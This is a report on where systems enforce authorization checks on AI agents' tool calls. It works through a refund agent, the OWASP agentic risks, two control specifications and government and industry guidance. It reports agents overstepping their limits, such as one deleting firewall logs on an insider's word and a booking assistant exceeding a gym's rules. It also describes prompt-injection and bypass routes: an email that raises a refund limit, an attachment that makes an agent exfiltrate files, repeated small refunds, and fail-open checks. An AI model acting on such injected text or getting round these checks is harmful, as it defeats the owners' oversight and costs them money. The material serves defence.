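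HackerDNA's *OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026)* quotes the general advice of the 2026 project's leaders: "Stop trying to build a model that cannot be fooled." They want developers to build the surrounding system so that nothing important breaks when the model is fooled. In OWASP's announcement (2026), Steve Wilson, who founded the LLM list, also calls for enforceable controls on what these systems can access, decide and do. The same reasoning applies to the system prompt. According to Respan, OWASP has long held that developers should never use it as a security control, which agrees with NIST's October tenets.

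*OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, an article from the security company Mend.io, points out that a company can't use this approach to restrict the permissions of agents and tool servers it hasn't listed. The article also claims that very few large companies have a reliable inventory, but it gives no figure, and Mend.io sells software that builds such inventories. The first point still holds, because if another team at the shop had set up a second refund agent without telling anyone, no rule in the first agent's runtime would apply to it.

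### Tool misuse (ASI02)

The agentic list grew out of the excessive agency entry. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, explain that the project had already discussed excessive agency before agents that plan, act and coordinate began to replace chatbots. According to OWASP (2025), more than 100 people contributed to the new list, and its review board included representatives of NIST and the European Commission. Their participation doesn't make the list NIST or EU policy.

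ASI02, tool misuse and exploitation, is the entry closest to the refund. It covers an agent that harmfully uses a legitimate tool it is allowed to call. Microsoft lists unsafe chaining of tools and ambiguous instructions among the causes. Chaining can cause the kind of leak that NIST's AC-4 control addresses, because a check that examines each call separately could approve both looking up a customer's address and sending the email.

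The identity company Auth0 concludes from ASI02 and the related risk of goal hijacking that agents need "intent gates". These treat the model's output as a proposal, which must pass a second check before the agent can move money, delete records or change system settings. Auth0 sells authorization software and presents the gate as a lesson from OWASP's risks, so its account is weaker evidence of what OWASP asks for than OWASP's own sentence about downstream systems. But the policy engine that Respan describes in the 2026 LLM list does the same job, which makes it more likely that OWASP wants a gate before execution.

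An intent gate has to hold the call before it takes effect, so the natural places for it are the runtime and the gateway. The runtime has the email, while the gateway is harder for a compromised agent to bypass if the network offers no other route to the tool.

Some misuse consists of calls that are each acceptable on their own. In *OWASP ASI02*, Bhavsar, Branconier and colleagues describe what OWASP calls loop amplification, in which an agent repeats its tool calls. If the shop's agent refunds 190 dollars ten times, it pays out 1,900 dollars without ever exceeding the 200-dollar limit. To prevent this, the component that applies the limit has to keep a running total for each order. OWASP's 2025 entry classed rate limits as damage control, which makes sense when a single call does the harm, but limiting the number of calls or their total value prevents harm that comes from repetition.

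### Identity and privilege abuse (ASI03)

ASI03 concerns what an agent can do with the identity and credentials it holds. According to TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List*, many agents inherit these from a person or another system. This inheritance creates the same attribution problem that Fisher and Galluzzo described for NIST.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03* lists several ways an attacker can exploit such an identity, one of which involves the time between a check and the action it was meant to cover. Suppose the authorization server gives the support agent a token to refund up to 200 dollars on order A-1047, and a staff member then refunds the same customer by telephone. The token is still genuine and the amount is still within the limit, but the customer has already been refunded. The payment system can catch this by checking its history when it makes the payment. A short-lived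 token only shortens the time in which this can happen.

A customer's request can also reach the payment system through a second agent. The shop's accounts department might have an agent that can refund up to 2,000 dollars. If the support agent passes on the customer's request as what looks like an ordinary internal instruction, the accounts agent can make the payment with its own valid credential. The refund would be within the accounts agent's limit, so the gateway and the payment system could refuse it only if the request also carried information about where it started. The Transaction Tokens specification is meant to provide that information.

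PointGuard AI recommends credentials limited to one task and a short time, authorization for each action, and signed "intent envelopes" that keep a token from being useful outside its original context. The first recommendation is close to NIST's advice. The second goes further than a login at the start of a session, because it requires checking the refund itself as well as the agent requesting it. PointGuard AI sells a product for this purpose. It reports incidents in 2026 in which one inherited token extended an agent's access, but it doesn't say how often its recommended measures would have stopped them.

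### Unexpected code execution (ASI05)

ASI05 deals with agents that run code nobody intended them to run. A program can check the refund tool's inputs because they are an order number and an amount. But a shell tool takes a command, which may be almost anything, and checking it against a schema can confirm that it is text but shows very little about what it will do.

In its 2025 advice on open-ended tools, OWASP considers an application that needs to write a file. It prefers a tool that only writes files to one that runs shell commands, because the shell tool could run any other command too. This decision is made at admission, so it removes the danger before the agent makes a call.

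Coding agents have to run some code, so the usual controls are in the execution environment: a sandbox, limits on the system functions a program may use, and rules on outgoing connections. A scanner can also examine generated code before it runs, but it may miss code that looks harmless until it receives particular data.

These controls also protect the refund. If the shop gave its support agent a shell for searching log files, the agent might find a payment credential on the machine and contact the payment service directly. This would bypass the schema, the gateway's refund rule and the tool's approval routine, so network rules or the cap on the payment account would have to stop the refund.

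The measures that the security companies associate with ASI02 and ASI03, together with the usual controls for ASI05, apply at more points than downstream authorization alone.

| Risk | Measure | Position |
|---|---|---|
| ASI02 | An intent gate before high-impact actions (Auth0) | Agent runtime or gateway |
| ASI03 | Credentials for one task and a short time (PointGuard AI) | Credential issuer |
| ASI03 | Authorization of each action (PointGuard AI) | Tool server or downstream system |
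| ASI03 | Signed intent envelopes (PointGuard AI) | Tool server, which has to verify them |
| ASI05 | Sandboxing and network limits | Execution environment |
| ASI05 | Scanning of generated code | Agent runtime |

Where a tool comes from is a separate matter, which OWASP treats under supply-chain risk (ASI04) and in its MCP Top 10.

### Least agency

The agentic list introduced the principle of least agency. Aikido, which sells security tools to developers, summarises it as granting an agent only the minimum autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. The principle is similar enough to least privilege that the two can be confused. Pomaranski writes in *Excessive agency vs. least agency* that least privilege limits what an agent can access, while least agency limits how freely it may use that access.

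Her example is an agent with permission to send email, which it can use to send a user's meeting notes or to write to everyone in the user's address book. Least privilege allows both. Under least agency, the second action exceeds the autonomy the task needs, so it should be handled differently, such as by asking for approval. For the shop, least privilege determines whether the support agent can issue refunds at all, while least agency determines whether it can issue one without asking, how many it can issue in a day and whether it can act on an email alone.

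The 2025 entry already named excessive autonomy as a cause of excessive agency, so the idea isn't entirely new. But the separate term is useful because an organisation can apply least privilege carefully and still let an agent do too much with its legitimate access.

Least agency can be applied at more than one enforcement position. The shop can leave a tool out at admission, limit sequences of calls in the runtime or require approval. Aikido's wording of the principle is difficult to test because nobody can measure a "minimum" of autonomy. Pomaranski cites a guide that Anthropic published in May 2026, which expresses the principle as limits on what each tool can do, how often and where. One such limit is "no more than one refund per order", which a program can enforce.

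Pomaranski's employer, ThreatLocker, demonstrated the combination on an email agent that opened an attachment with a hidden instruction. The instruction told the agent to read a file outside its working directory, start an unapproved program to package the data, and send the package to an outside address. Without constraints, the agent did all three. With them, file permissions stopped the first step, a rule on which programs the agent could start covered the second, and network policy covered the third. The constrained agent still completed its proper task.

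The company designed and ran this one scenario with its own products, so it doesn't show how often such controls succeed. All three barriers were in the execution environment. They worked because the attack needed a forbidden file, program or destination, whereas the 1,900-dollar refund needs none of these.

### Requirements that can be tested

Auditors need something to test as well as a list of risks, and OWASP's guides partly provide it. OWASP describes its Securing Agentic Applications Guide, from July 2025, as technical advice for designing and deploying agents. The AI Testing Guide sets out methods for testing whether a system has the listed weaknesses. For detailed requirements, the 2025 entry on excessive agency refers developers to the Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), a catalogue of security controls for software, and emphasises its advice about cleaning inputs.

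ASVS suits the tool server well because a tool server is ordinary software that receives requests from an untrusted source. The server must reject an out-of-range amount whether the request came from a web form or a language model. General software requirements are less helpful for deciding whether an agent needs approval, or whether two permitted calls are dangerous together.

The AI Exchange has a more specific requirement for tool calls. OWASP asks for an audit trail that records:

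- the agent's identity, the type of action, the target and the parameters
- the policy decision to permit or deny the action, with a short reason
- the context of the task and the outcome

The trail has to be in tamper-evident storage that the agent can't modify. Although this is a logging requirement, the shop can meet it only if some component decides on each action. The requirement doesn't specify which one. An auditor could pick ten refunds and ask for the decision on each. If the log contains ten payments and no decisions, the shop has no working check, even if its design documents describe one.

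The shop could also test whether it follows OWASP's 2025 advice on downstream authorization by using the tool server's own credential to send a 1,900-dollar refund straight to the payment system's test environment, bypassing the agent, the runtime and the gateway. If the payment system accepts the refund, the limit is enforced only before requests reach that system, and the shop hasn't followed the advice, even though its earlier check may work well.

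### One check or two?

The wording of the 2025 entry suggests that authorization in the downstream system can coexist with a gate before execution. OWASP contrasts the downstream system with the model, and it doesn't argue against a gateway or a runtime check. It also insists on validating every request, which is compatible with several checks in a row.

OWASP sometimes allows a choice of defences. In the 2025 entry's example, a malicious email tricks an assistant into forwarding private messages. OWASP suggests a tool that can only read mail, a read-only credential, or making the user press "send" on every message, and joins these options with "and/or". Any one of them would stop the attack, and all three are practical because the assistant doesn't need to send mail by itself. The support agent does need to make refunds, so the shop has to judge individual calls instead of removing the ability.

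Google's advice to app developers explicitly combines the two checks. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities* recommends that backend services authenticate, authorize and validate every request themselves, and that developers validate the arguments a model generates before any action executes. This is only Google's interpretation of the OWASP risk, but it is the most natural way to read the two pieces of advice together.

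The checks also catch different mistakes, because the runtime has the customer's email and the payment system has the refund history. If either one blocks the refund, the money stays in the account, so the only harm from conflicting results is a delayed refund.

The drawback is that the shop has to maintain the same rule twice. If it lowers its limit to 150 dollars in the gate but forgets to do so in the payment system, an agent that bypasses the gate can still refund 200 dollars. A shared policy decision point would avoid this.

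When the two lists differ, the shop should start with the agentic one, because its agent calls tools. Invicti, a security testing company, notes that the 2026 entry on excessive agency refers readers to the agentic list when the model acts on its own, and according to Respan, OWASP advises reading both. The lists cover different parts of the subject, so choosing one doesn't settle where a particular check belongs. The 2025 sentence is still the clearest instruction on that, and the shop should keep the limit in the payment system even if it has a gate. These texts give less detailed support for the gate, although OWASP has since taken on the Agent Control Standard, a donated specification for enforcing rules while an agent runs.

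Anyone who writes these references into a contract should include the year. LLM06 meant excessive agency in the 2025 edition, but in the 2026 edition it means unbounded consumption, or runaway computing costs. A supplier that promises only to "address LLM06" could keep that promise under the 2026 list by capping spending on its model, and still leave the refund tool without any limit.

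## How would a standard checkpoint inside the agent's runtime work?

In its lists, OWASP asks for a gate before a tool call executes but does not specify how the agent runtime should consult it. Two specifications from 2026 define that exchange, and both are abbreviated ACS. The Agent Control Standard, coordinated by two people from the security company Zenity, launched on 27 May. In September, OWASP announced that the standard had been donated to its GenAI Security Project. Microsoft released its Agent Control Specification in June as part of its Agent Governance Toolkit. The two projects use different message formats and sets of verdicts.

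Both projects use the same basic design. Before the refund tool runs, the runtime sends a description of the call to a separate component, the policy decision point (PDP), then waits for a verdict and acts on it. The runtime, which both projects often call the host, is the policy enforcement point (PEP).

### Hooks and the Guardian

The Agent Control Standard is built on hooks. *Standardizing the Control Plane for AI Agents* (Fogel, 2026) describes a hook as a callback that the runtime makes before an action, with enough context for a separate "Guardian Agent" to evaluate the action. Many coding agents and agent frameworks already have hooks, each in its own format. The standard defines a common format, so that an organization could use the same Guardian Agent with agents from several suppliers.

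When the model asks for the 1,900-dollar refund, the runtime sends the Guardian a message called `steps/toolCallRequest`, which contains the tool's name and arguments and identifies the agent and the session. The Guardian can return one of five verdicts:

- **allow**: the runtime calls the refund tool with 1,900 dollars
- **deny**: the runtime doesn't call it
- **modify**: the runtime calls it with arguments the Guardian has changed, such as 200 dollars
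- **ask**: the runtime puts the question to a person
- **defer**: the decision waits for more context, a person's approval or a timeout

Modify is a poor choice for this refund. The Guardian can lower the amount to 200 dollars, but the intended amount may have been 190, or the customer may not be owed anything.

Accounts of the standard differ on the number of verdicts. The launch release from the Agent Control Standard lists only allow, deny and modify, as does OWASP's *Supported hooks*, which documents a very similar and apparently earlier design called AOS. The text of the standard's version 0.1.0 requires all five. That version went public in May. Contributors were still building against it in late June, and OWASP gave no newer version number when it announced the donation.

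That version defines 16 hooks. Some cover the start and end of a session and of each turn, an outside event that triggers the agent, the user's message, the agent's response, and the request and result of a tool call. Others cover knowledge lookups, memory reads and writes, the moments before and after the runtime condenses a long conversation, and the start and end of a subagent (a second agent that the first one launches).

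A runtime needs to implement only six of them to conform: session start, an incoming message or trigger, tool request, tool result, agent response and session end. It should implement the others where it can observe the event. The refund passes through a mandatory hook, but a conforming runtime might not report that the agent had saved "the limit is now 2,000 dollars" to its memory.

Developers can add the standard to existing products without rewriting the agent. *Add adapters/ with Claude Code, Cursor, and NAT reference implementations* (bar-capsule, 2026) proposes adding adapters to the project that do this for two coding agents and NVIDIA's Agent Toolkit. Claude Code, for example, runs a small program before each tool call and waits for its output. The program passes the call to the Guardian and translates the verdict into a format Claude Code accepts.

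### The trace and the inventory

The standard has two more layers, both optional. The trace layer emits an event for each step the agent takes, with the Guardian's decision attached. The events use OpenTelemetry or OCSF, formats that monitoring and security software already reads, and could supply much of the audit trail that OWASP asks for in its AI Exchange.

The Agent Control Standard requires a conforming system to keep a chain of entries for each session, even without the trace layer. Each entry's hash, a short fingerprint of its contents, depends on the one before, so altering an old entry breaks the chain. The chain must cover information about each step, but it must include a hash of the request itself only if the system claims a further option called ACS-Audit. Without that hash, the chain might prove that the Guardian ruled on a refund but not that the refund was for 1,900 dollars.

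The inventory layer produces an Agent Bill of Materials (AgBOM), a list of the agent's models, tool servers, tools, knowledge sources, memory stores and connected agents. The runtime sends the list at the start of a session, before any hook that carries content, and the Guardian can refuse the session if the list includes a banned component. A further option requires the runtime to report every change during the session. A shop that claims support for only the basic inventory gets just the list from the start of the session, which wouldn't show that someone had later swapped the refund tool for another version.

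### Microsoft's eight intervention points

Microsoft argues that system prompts are not enforceable, that rules embedded in application code are hard to audit, and that general policy engines do not account for an agent's successive steps. In its example, a Slack token is safe for posting a meeting summary but becomes dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document. An ordinary access check on the token gives the same result in both cases.

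The Agent Governance Toolkit's *Agent Control Specification (ACS)* has the runtime consult a policy at eight intervention points, and the policy evaluates something different at each.

| Intervention point | What the policy evaluates | In the refund example |
|---|---|---|
| `agent_startup` | Information about the agent or session before it begins | The support agent's configuration |
| `input` | A request from outside | The customer's email |
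| `pre_model_call` | Messages, context and tool definitions on their way to the model | The email, the shop's instructions and the tool list |
| `post_model_call` | The model's response, before the runtime acts on it | The text containing the proposed call |
| `pre_tool_call` | One tool call, before it runs | `refund`, order A-1047, 1,900 dollars |
| `post_tool_call` | One tool result, before it returns to the agent | The report that the payment succeeded |
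| `output` | The final response | The reply to the customer |
| `agent_shutdown` | Information and summaries from the end of the session | The session's record for the audit log |

The policy engine also receives the name of the intervention point, any "annotations" (findings from classifiers or other services), and a "snapshot" of whatever context the runtime supplies. The snapshot can include who the agent is acting for, earlier tool calls, and whether a person has approved the action. At the two tool points, the engine also receives the tool's name and security labels.

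These labels address the Slack problem. The runtime tracks where data came from and labels it, the shop gives each tool a clearance, and the policy compares the label with the clearance. The shop can then write the kind of rule that NIST's AC-4 control requires, but the runtime still has to follow the data through the model.

Microsoft has also changed its verdicts. The June announcement listed allow, warn, deny and escalate, with redaction as a separate effect. The later documentation replaces redaction with a fifth verdict, transform, which corresponds to modify in the Agent Control Standard. Escalate sends the call to a person or an approval system. Warn records or displays a warning but lets the call proceed, so it wouldn't stop the 1,900 dollars from leaving the shop's account.

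### Stateless, deterministic and fail-closed

Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* promises that the engine has three properties, each narrower than it may sound.

The engine is stateless, so it keeps no information between calls that could affect a later verdict, including the running total needed to catch repeated small refunds. The runtime has to put that total in the snapshot, and the shop has to write a rule that reads it. The advantage of a stateless engine is that an auditor can replay a decision from its inputs.

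Deterministic verdicts, such as those from AWS's Cedar rules, depend only on the policy and its inputs. At this checkpoint, the inputs include annotations, which a language model can write. If the model annotates the same email differently a second time, the verdict can change too.

A fail-closed engine denies the call if the engine itself fails. Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* has the reader test this by pointing the configuration at a nonexistent field for the tool's name, and the engine denies the call. Failing closed doesn't protect against gaps in the shop's own rules. The tutorial's policy allows calls by default and lists exceptions, so it also allows any call that should have been an exception but wasn't listed.

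### A policy that refuses the refund

Adapting the tutorial to the shop takes two files. One tells the engine to consult the refund policy at `pre_tool_call` and where to find the tool's name and arguments. The engine then gives the policy an input like this, with the snapshot left out:

```json
{
  "intervention_point": "pre_tool_call",
  "policy_target": {
    "kind": "tool_args",
    "value": { "order": "A-1047", "amount": 1900 }
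  },
  "tool": { "name": "refund" }
}
```

The other file contains the policy, here in Rego, the language of the widely used Open Policy Agent:

```rego
package shop.refunds

import rego.v1

default verdict := {
  "decision": "deny",
  "reason": "not_permitted"
}

verdict := {"decision": "allow"} if {
  input.intervention_point == "pre_tool_call"
  input.tool.name == "refund"
  input.policy_target.value.amount > 0
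  input.policy_target.value.amount <= 200
}
```

All four conditions must hold for the engine to return "allow". An amount of 1,900 fails the last one, so the verdict stays at "deny". The shop's program calls the refund tool through a function named `run_tool()`, which raises an error on a denial instead of running the tool. Because the policy starts from "deny", it also refuses a call with no amount. The shop would need to add a rule for each of the agent's other tools, such as the one that looks up orders.

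### Who judges, and what if there is no answer?

| | Agent Control Standard | Microsoft's Agent Control Specification |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 0.1.0 | 0.3.1-beta, a public preview |
| Who decides | A separate Guardian | A policy engine that the runtime calls |
| Who enforces | The runtime | The runtime |
| Can the judge be a model? | Yes, though it can also be a rule engine | A model can supply evidence, and a policy normally decides |
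| If the judge fails | By default, the call proceeds and the runtime records the failure | The engine denies the call |

The standard defines the messages and lets each supplier choose how its Guardian Agent reaches a decision, so the Guardian need not be an AI agent, despite its name. bar-capsule expects a production Guardian to be a policy engine that uses a language such as Rego or Cedar. A supplier could also use a language model, but letting the model make the final decision would conflict with NIST's tenet that access decisions be deterministic.

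Microsoft keeps the two jobs further apart. A model can read the customer's email and report that it contains no request for money, and a fixed rule can then refer the refund to a member of staff. This works best if the model's findings can only make the policy stricter. An email with injected instructions might then lead the model to report that a 150-dollar refund is deserved, but it couldn't raise the limit to 2,000 dollars. Microsoft also allows a "custom" policy type that calls code supplied by the shop. That code could presumably use a model, so a buyer should ask which policy type a product uses.

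The projects differ most on what should happen when the judge doesn't answer. According to bar-capsule, the Agent Control Standard by default lets the action proceed and writes an audit event. This keeps agents working when the Guardian is down, which may be reasonable for looking up delivery dates. It is a bad default for payments, because an outage would remove the refund limit and so give an attacker a reason to cause an outage. An operator can choose to refuse the action instead, and bar-capsule's installer for Claude Code chooses refusal for the hooks that run before a tool call and before the model receives a user's prompt.

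Microsoft's engine denies the call if it fails internally, and the runtime must also block an escalated call if no approval system is available. The engine runs as a library inside the shop's own program, so it doesn't depend on a connection to a remote Guardian. But if the program never loads the engine, or catches its error and calls the refund tool anyway, there is no verdict to enforce.

### The dependence on the runtime

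Both designs need the runtime to submit the call, describe it correctly and enforce the verdict. The discussion of bar-capsule's adapters includes failures at all three steps.

The most instructive fault appeared when a Gemini model drove an agent through the NVIDIA adapter. The adapter looked for the tool's arguments in the wrong place and sent the Guardian an empty set. The model had called a tool to run a command that deletes files, and the Guardian allowed the call because it never received the command. A rule that refuses only refunds above 200 dollars would fail the same way because it would have no amount to compare. Earlier tests had missed the fault because they supplied the arguments in a form that the live agent didn't use.

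The same adapter also ignored some of the Guardian's changes. If the Guardian had reduced the refund to 200 dollars, the tool would still have received 1,900. The first versions of the two coding-agent adapters treated any verdict they didn't recognise as permission. A reviewer pointed this out and objected to calling the adapters reference implementations before such problems were fixed, because people copy reference code into their own systems.

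Other gaps come from the products themselves. The reviewer noted that a Claude Code hook can't block the start of a subagent, and that a denial after a tool has run can't undo what the tool did. After the refund, for example, a hook can keep the payment report from the model, but the money has already been sent. All three adapters can only observe the agent's final response, even though the standard lets a Guardian deny it.

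In reply, bar-capsule corrected the message format, made unrecognised verdicts block the call if the operator has chosen to refuse calls on failure, and changed the example Guardian to block the tool call that launches a subagent unless the operator permits it. The documentation now says that only hooks that run before an action can block it. The tests are also stricter, and one creates a file, has the agent try to delete it, and checks that the file is still there after the Guardian blocks the deletion.

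These repairs make a cooperating runtime more reliable, but they can't cover actions that never pass through it. Calls from an agent without hooks never reach the Guardian. If an agent has a shell, the hook receives the command that starts a script, but not the requests the script later sends. The user's own settings are also a weak point. The Claude Code adapter installs its hooks in a settings file in the user's home directory. Another commenter suggested using the centrally managed settings file instead, because it is more isolated from the user.

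The projects mostly accept this dependence rather than solve it. According to bar-capsule, the framework has to wait for the verdict and apply it, which the standard requires but the Guardian can't enforce. A Guardian may refuse a session if the runtime lacks an option the Guardian's policy needs, but this only affects runtimes that contact it. Fogel wants the control to follow an agent from one product to the next, so each product would have to implement the hooks. Microsoft says its specification leaves running the agent and choosing its tools to the host. The wider toolkit adds identity, sandboxing and audit.

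Aviatrix, a Microsoft partner, writes in *Containment Plugin for Microsoft Agent Control Specification* that governance frameworks "cannot guarantee every agent process loads and honors that policy." It sells a product that enforces policy in the network, which even an agent without hooks must use to send traffic. The product can block a forbidden destination, but Aviatrix listed rules that depend on session history or human approval as pending until a release planned for late summer 2026.

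### Adoption

Both projects have supporters, but there is little public evidence of how widely they are used. Pillar Security, where Fogel works, says it is adopting the Agent Control Standard across its platform. Joch's *Hooks (Instrument)* describes gateways that implement every standard hook of the AOS design and use a rule engine as the default Guardian. This shows that a gateway can host these checks. The adapters for Claude Code, Cursor and NVIDIA's toolkit came through the standard's own project, so they aren't evidence that the companies behind those products have adopted it.

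Microsoft publishes statements from 11 partners, including IBM, KPMG and CrewAI, which makes a framework for building agents. IBM says it has used its experience with the specification to build agents for clients, and KPMG and Aviatrix took part in a private preview. None of the statements includes a count of deployments or of harmful calls that the checks stopped. Microsoft warns that the programming interfaces and the policy file's format may change before general release, so a shop that writes its refund rule now may have to revise it.

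## Where do government cyber agencies and industry bodies place the check?

Government cyber agencies and industry bodies mostly want a policy service outside the model to decide on each request, but some are clearer than others about which component should then block the call. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, gives the most complete answer for the 1,900-dollar refund, because its worked example has a payment system check the amount.

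### The Five Eyes guidance

Six agencies from the Five Eyes countries (Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom) released joint guidance on 1 May 2026, according to CISA (2026). The guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), has no legal force. Its broadest recommendation is to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. In two of its scenarios, an attacker ends up manipulating payments or refunds, so a cautious shop might conclude that its agent shouldn't pay refunds at all.

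For agents that do act, the agencies recommend verifying identity and authorization "using a centralised policy decision point for each request". They specify which component makes the decision, but not which one holds the tool call until the decision is made.

One of the scenarios shows why the authorization decision has to be fresh. A company's agent sorts customer support tickets and calls internal tools to look up accounts. The company adds another supplier's scheduling component and gives it broad access at start-up. An attacker then takes over the component. Because the agent relies on a saved authorization decision, which the agencies call a stale "allow", the attacker can use account functions that should need a new check each time, and from there reach neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds.

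A check on each request removes the stale decision, though the policy still has to include the amount to stop the 1,900-dollar refund.

The policy may also need to take into account who made the request. In another scenario, an agent installs software patches, and an insider tells it to clean up the firewall logs as well. The insider isn't in the privileged IT group, but the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it. Similarly, the customer who writes a new refund limit into an email lacks authority that the agent has.

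On where to block a call, the agencies recommend controls wherever information enters or leaves the system, including at tool calls. They also list "API-level safety policies" among the hard constraints. An API is the interface through which one program calls another, so this suggests blocking the call at the tool server, the payment system or a gateway in front of them, though the shop still has to choose which.

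The agencies also suggest a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before they are executed. It would probably also be a language model, and it could read the same injected email. It could not make the final decision under NIST's tenet that access decisions be deterministic. The agencies present it as one of several layers, including rule-based filters, so the shop could use it to flag a suspicious refund and enforce the refund limit with a fixed rule.

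### Registers, approved tools and human approval

The guidance is more specific about decisions made before a call. It says that each agent should have its own cryptographic identity, and that the organization should keep a registry of agents, periodically compare it with the agents actually running, and deny access to any that aren't listed. The refund tool would then refuse an agent that another team had set up without registering it, if the tool or its gateway checks the registry.

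The agencies recommend an "approved allow list of tools and versions" that the organization regularly verifies. Because the list includes versions, a supplier's update to the refund tool would need a new approval before the agent could use it. The agencies also warn that an incomplete or outdated list can give agents more access than the organization intended.

They ask for the minimum privileges a task requires, just-in-time credentials for high-impact actions, and a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call. They also say agents shouldn't be able to change their own privileges.

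The agencies say a person should approve high-impact actions in advance, and that the system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions those are. If the shop let the model judge which refunds were unusual enough to need approval, the email could cause it to treat a 1,900-dollar refund as routine. A 200-dollar threshold in the runtime's settings would require approval for that refund whatever the email contained.

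The agencies list system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (sending data out of the network) as examples of actions that need approval. If the shop required approval for all network egress, staff would have to approve every reply to a customer, which would risk the approval fatigue that Fisher and Galluzzo warn about. The agencies also recommend classifying actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility, which gives the shop a better basis for choosing which actions need approval.

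A case from August 2026 shows the value of checking tool calls in the system that receives them. ABC News reported that an AI assistant had changed an Australian gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) connected the incident to its warnings about agents that reach a goal by an unintended route. Asking the user to confirm the booking might not have helped, because the user wanted the class. The booking system would have refused the booking if it had enforced a limit that a customer's account couldn't change.

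### Checks at every hop

The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (version 1.0, 20 March 2026) is much more specific about enforcement. The coalition is a project of the standards body OASIS, and contributors to the paper include staff of Google, Amazon, IBM, Meta and Cisco. The paper uses MUST and SHOULD as a technical specification does, but it binds only organizations that choose to adopt it.

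It sets out nine principles. In summary, organizations should:

1. treat each agent as an identity in its own right
2. avoid permanent, broad access
3. keep an agent's own rights separate from those it exercises for somebody else
4. tie the identity to the exact code and model where the stakes are higher
5. enforce access at every hop and at the final resource
6. be able to reconstruct what each agent did and with what permission
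7. build on existing identity systems
8. use gateways as boundaries that enforce policy
9. follow zero-trust principles and regulation

The fifth requires authentication and authorization at each step of the chain and at the tool, API or data system at its end, "not only at the initial gateway". The gateway, the tool server and the payment system would therefore each check the refund. The coalition also says that enforcement must occur at agents, which makes the runtime another place to check.

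The paper's worked example is an agent that reads invoices, compares them with purchase orders and makes small payments by itself. Its sample rule allows a payment only if all of these conditions hold:

- the agent has the role of invoice agent
- the person it acts for is an accounts-payable analyst
- the amount is no more than 5,000
- the supplier is on an approved list
- the risk score is below 70

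In the example, the payment API enforces the amount thresholds and the supplier list, and requires further approval for larger payments. NIST leaves this check on arguments unassigned. The shop could use a threshold of 200 instead of 5,000, and a list of orders with open complaints instead of the supplier list.

The risk score is less certain. The coalition recommends feeding behavioural analytics and anomaly detection into policies, and their results can be wrong. But because every condition has to hold, a mistakenly low score could let through a suspicious payment within the limit, but not a payment of 6,000.

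The condition about the analyst fits the shop less well. In the coalition's example, a member of the accounts team signs in and starts the session. The shop's agent starts when a customer sends an email, and the customer has no role in the shop. The shop could have a staff member open each refund case, or let the agent use its own rights with a low limit.

Gateways should validate the agent's credential, evaluate a policy for each request and forward only a narrower credential. For highly capable agents, they must also fail closed, with a planned fallback such as human approval or stopping the agent. The coalition's scale puts the invoice agent in that class, so the shop's agent probably belongs there too. If so, a refund gateway that lost contact with its policy engine would have to refuse payments, whereas the Agent Control Standard's default lets them proceed. The coalition counts MCP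 servers as gateways, so "gateway" may mean a separate service in one document and the tool server itself in another.

The fourth principle is strict but gives little protection against the refund. It requires a higher-risk agent to prove, while it runs, that its code matches a signed manifest. This can reveal that someone has swapped the model. A malicious email doesn't change the code or the model, so the agent would pass the test and still request 1,900 dollars.

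In the first phase of adoption, an organization finds and registers its agents, stops using shared accounts and records actions in a log that nobody can alter. The second phase adds short-lived tokens and policies based on context. A shop that stopped after the first phase could trace the overpayment to its support agent but might have nothing in place to prevent it.

### Narrowing authority as it is passed on

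Every agent in the coalition's design has two sets of permissions. Its own rights belong to the agent, and its delegated rights come from whoever it acts for. A delegated token names both parties. If a member of staff had opened the refund case, the main contents of the token might look like this, where the fields inside `authorization_details` are the shop's own:

```json
{
  "sub": "staff-member-17",
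  "act": { "sub": "support-agent" },
  "scope": "refund",
  "authorization_details": [
    { "type": "refund", "order": "A-1047", "max_amount": 200 }
  ]
}
```

The `sub` field identifies the person and `act` identifies the agent. The last field uses Rich Authorization Requests, the OAuth extension that NIST also recommends.

Suppose the support agent hands the job to the accounts agent, which can refund up to 2,000 dollars on its own authority. Under the Coalition for Secure AI rules, the delegated scope must not exceed what the delegating party could do, so the accounts agent can refund at most 200 dollars for this request. The scope should also shrink at each hop, but this is only a recommendation (a SHOULD), so a chain that keeps the 200-dollar limit throughout still conforms.

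This works only if the accounts agent uses the delegated token. If it pays with its own credential, the 2,000-dollar limit replaces the original one. The payment system must therefore require a delegated token for requests that start with the support agent, and the accounts agent's runtime must make sure those requests include one.

The coalition recommends a maximum number of hops in a delegation chain, which an organization can enforce through short token lifetimes and restrictions on which service may accept each token. If someone withdraws a delegation, every later delegation that depends on it should end too. The shop can't control the whole chain when it includes another company's agents, so the coalition asks it at least to limit the scope and lifetime of the access it delegates.

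The paper also suggests a way to stop an agent from emailing customers' addresses to an attacker. A policy can mark an agent as "tainted" once it has handled sensitive data, and bar it from outside services until someone or something clears the mark. This avoids having to work out which words in an email came from the database. But it would also interrupt a support agent's legitimate work, which is mostly looking up customers and writing to them.

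### Default-deny at the tool invocation layer

The SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, published guidance with AWS in its 2026 Cloud Security Exchange eBook. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS and Eric Johnson of SANS wrote the chapter with three AWS specialists. They write that "the model is never the control" and consider default-deny at the point where an agent invokes a tool to be the most critical design pattern they cover, according to Help Net Security's *Your AI agent's system prompt is not a security control*.

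Default-deny means refusing any call that no rule permits. A policy engine evaluates each call based on what the call touches and what would happen if it went wrong. Rittenhouse and Johnson name Cedar and Open Policy Agent as suitable software.

The "tool invocation layer" refers to a point in a tool call's path more than to a particular component. The runtime could apply the rule just before it sends the call, a gateway could apply it in transit, or the tool server could apply it on arrival. AWS's own product applies it in the gateway, which can inspect a call's individual parameters, according to AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*.

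AWS sells these controls. Rittenhouse oversees three of its security products, and AWS's *Agentic security*, the post promoting the chapter, recommends all three. That doesn't make the advice wrong, but neither AWS's posts nor Help Net Security's account reports a test of how many harmful calls default-deny stops.

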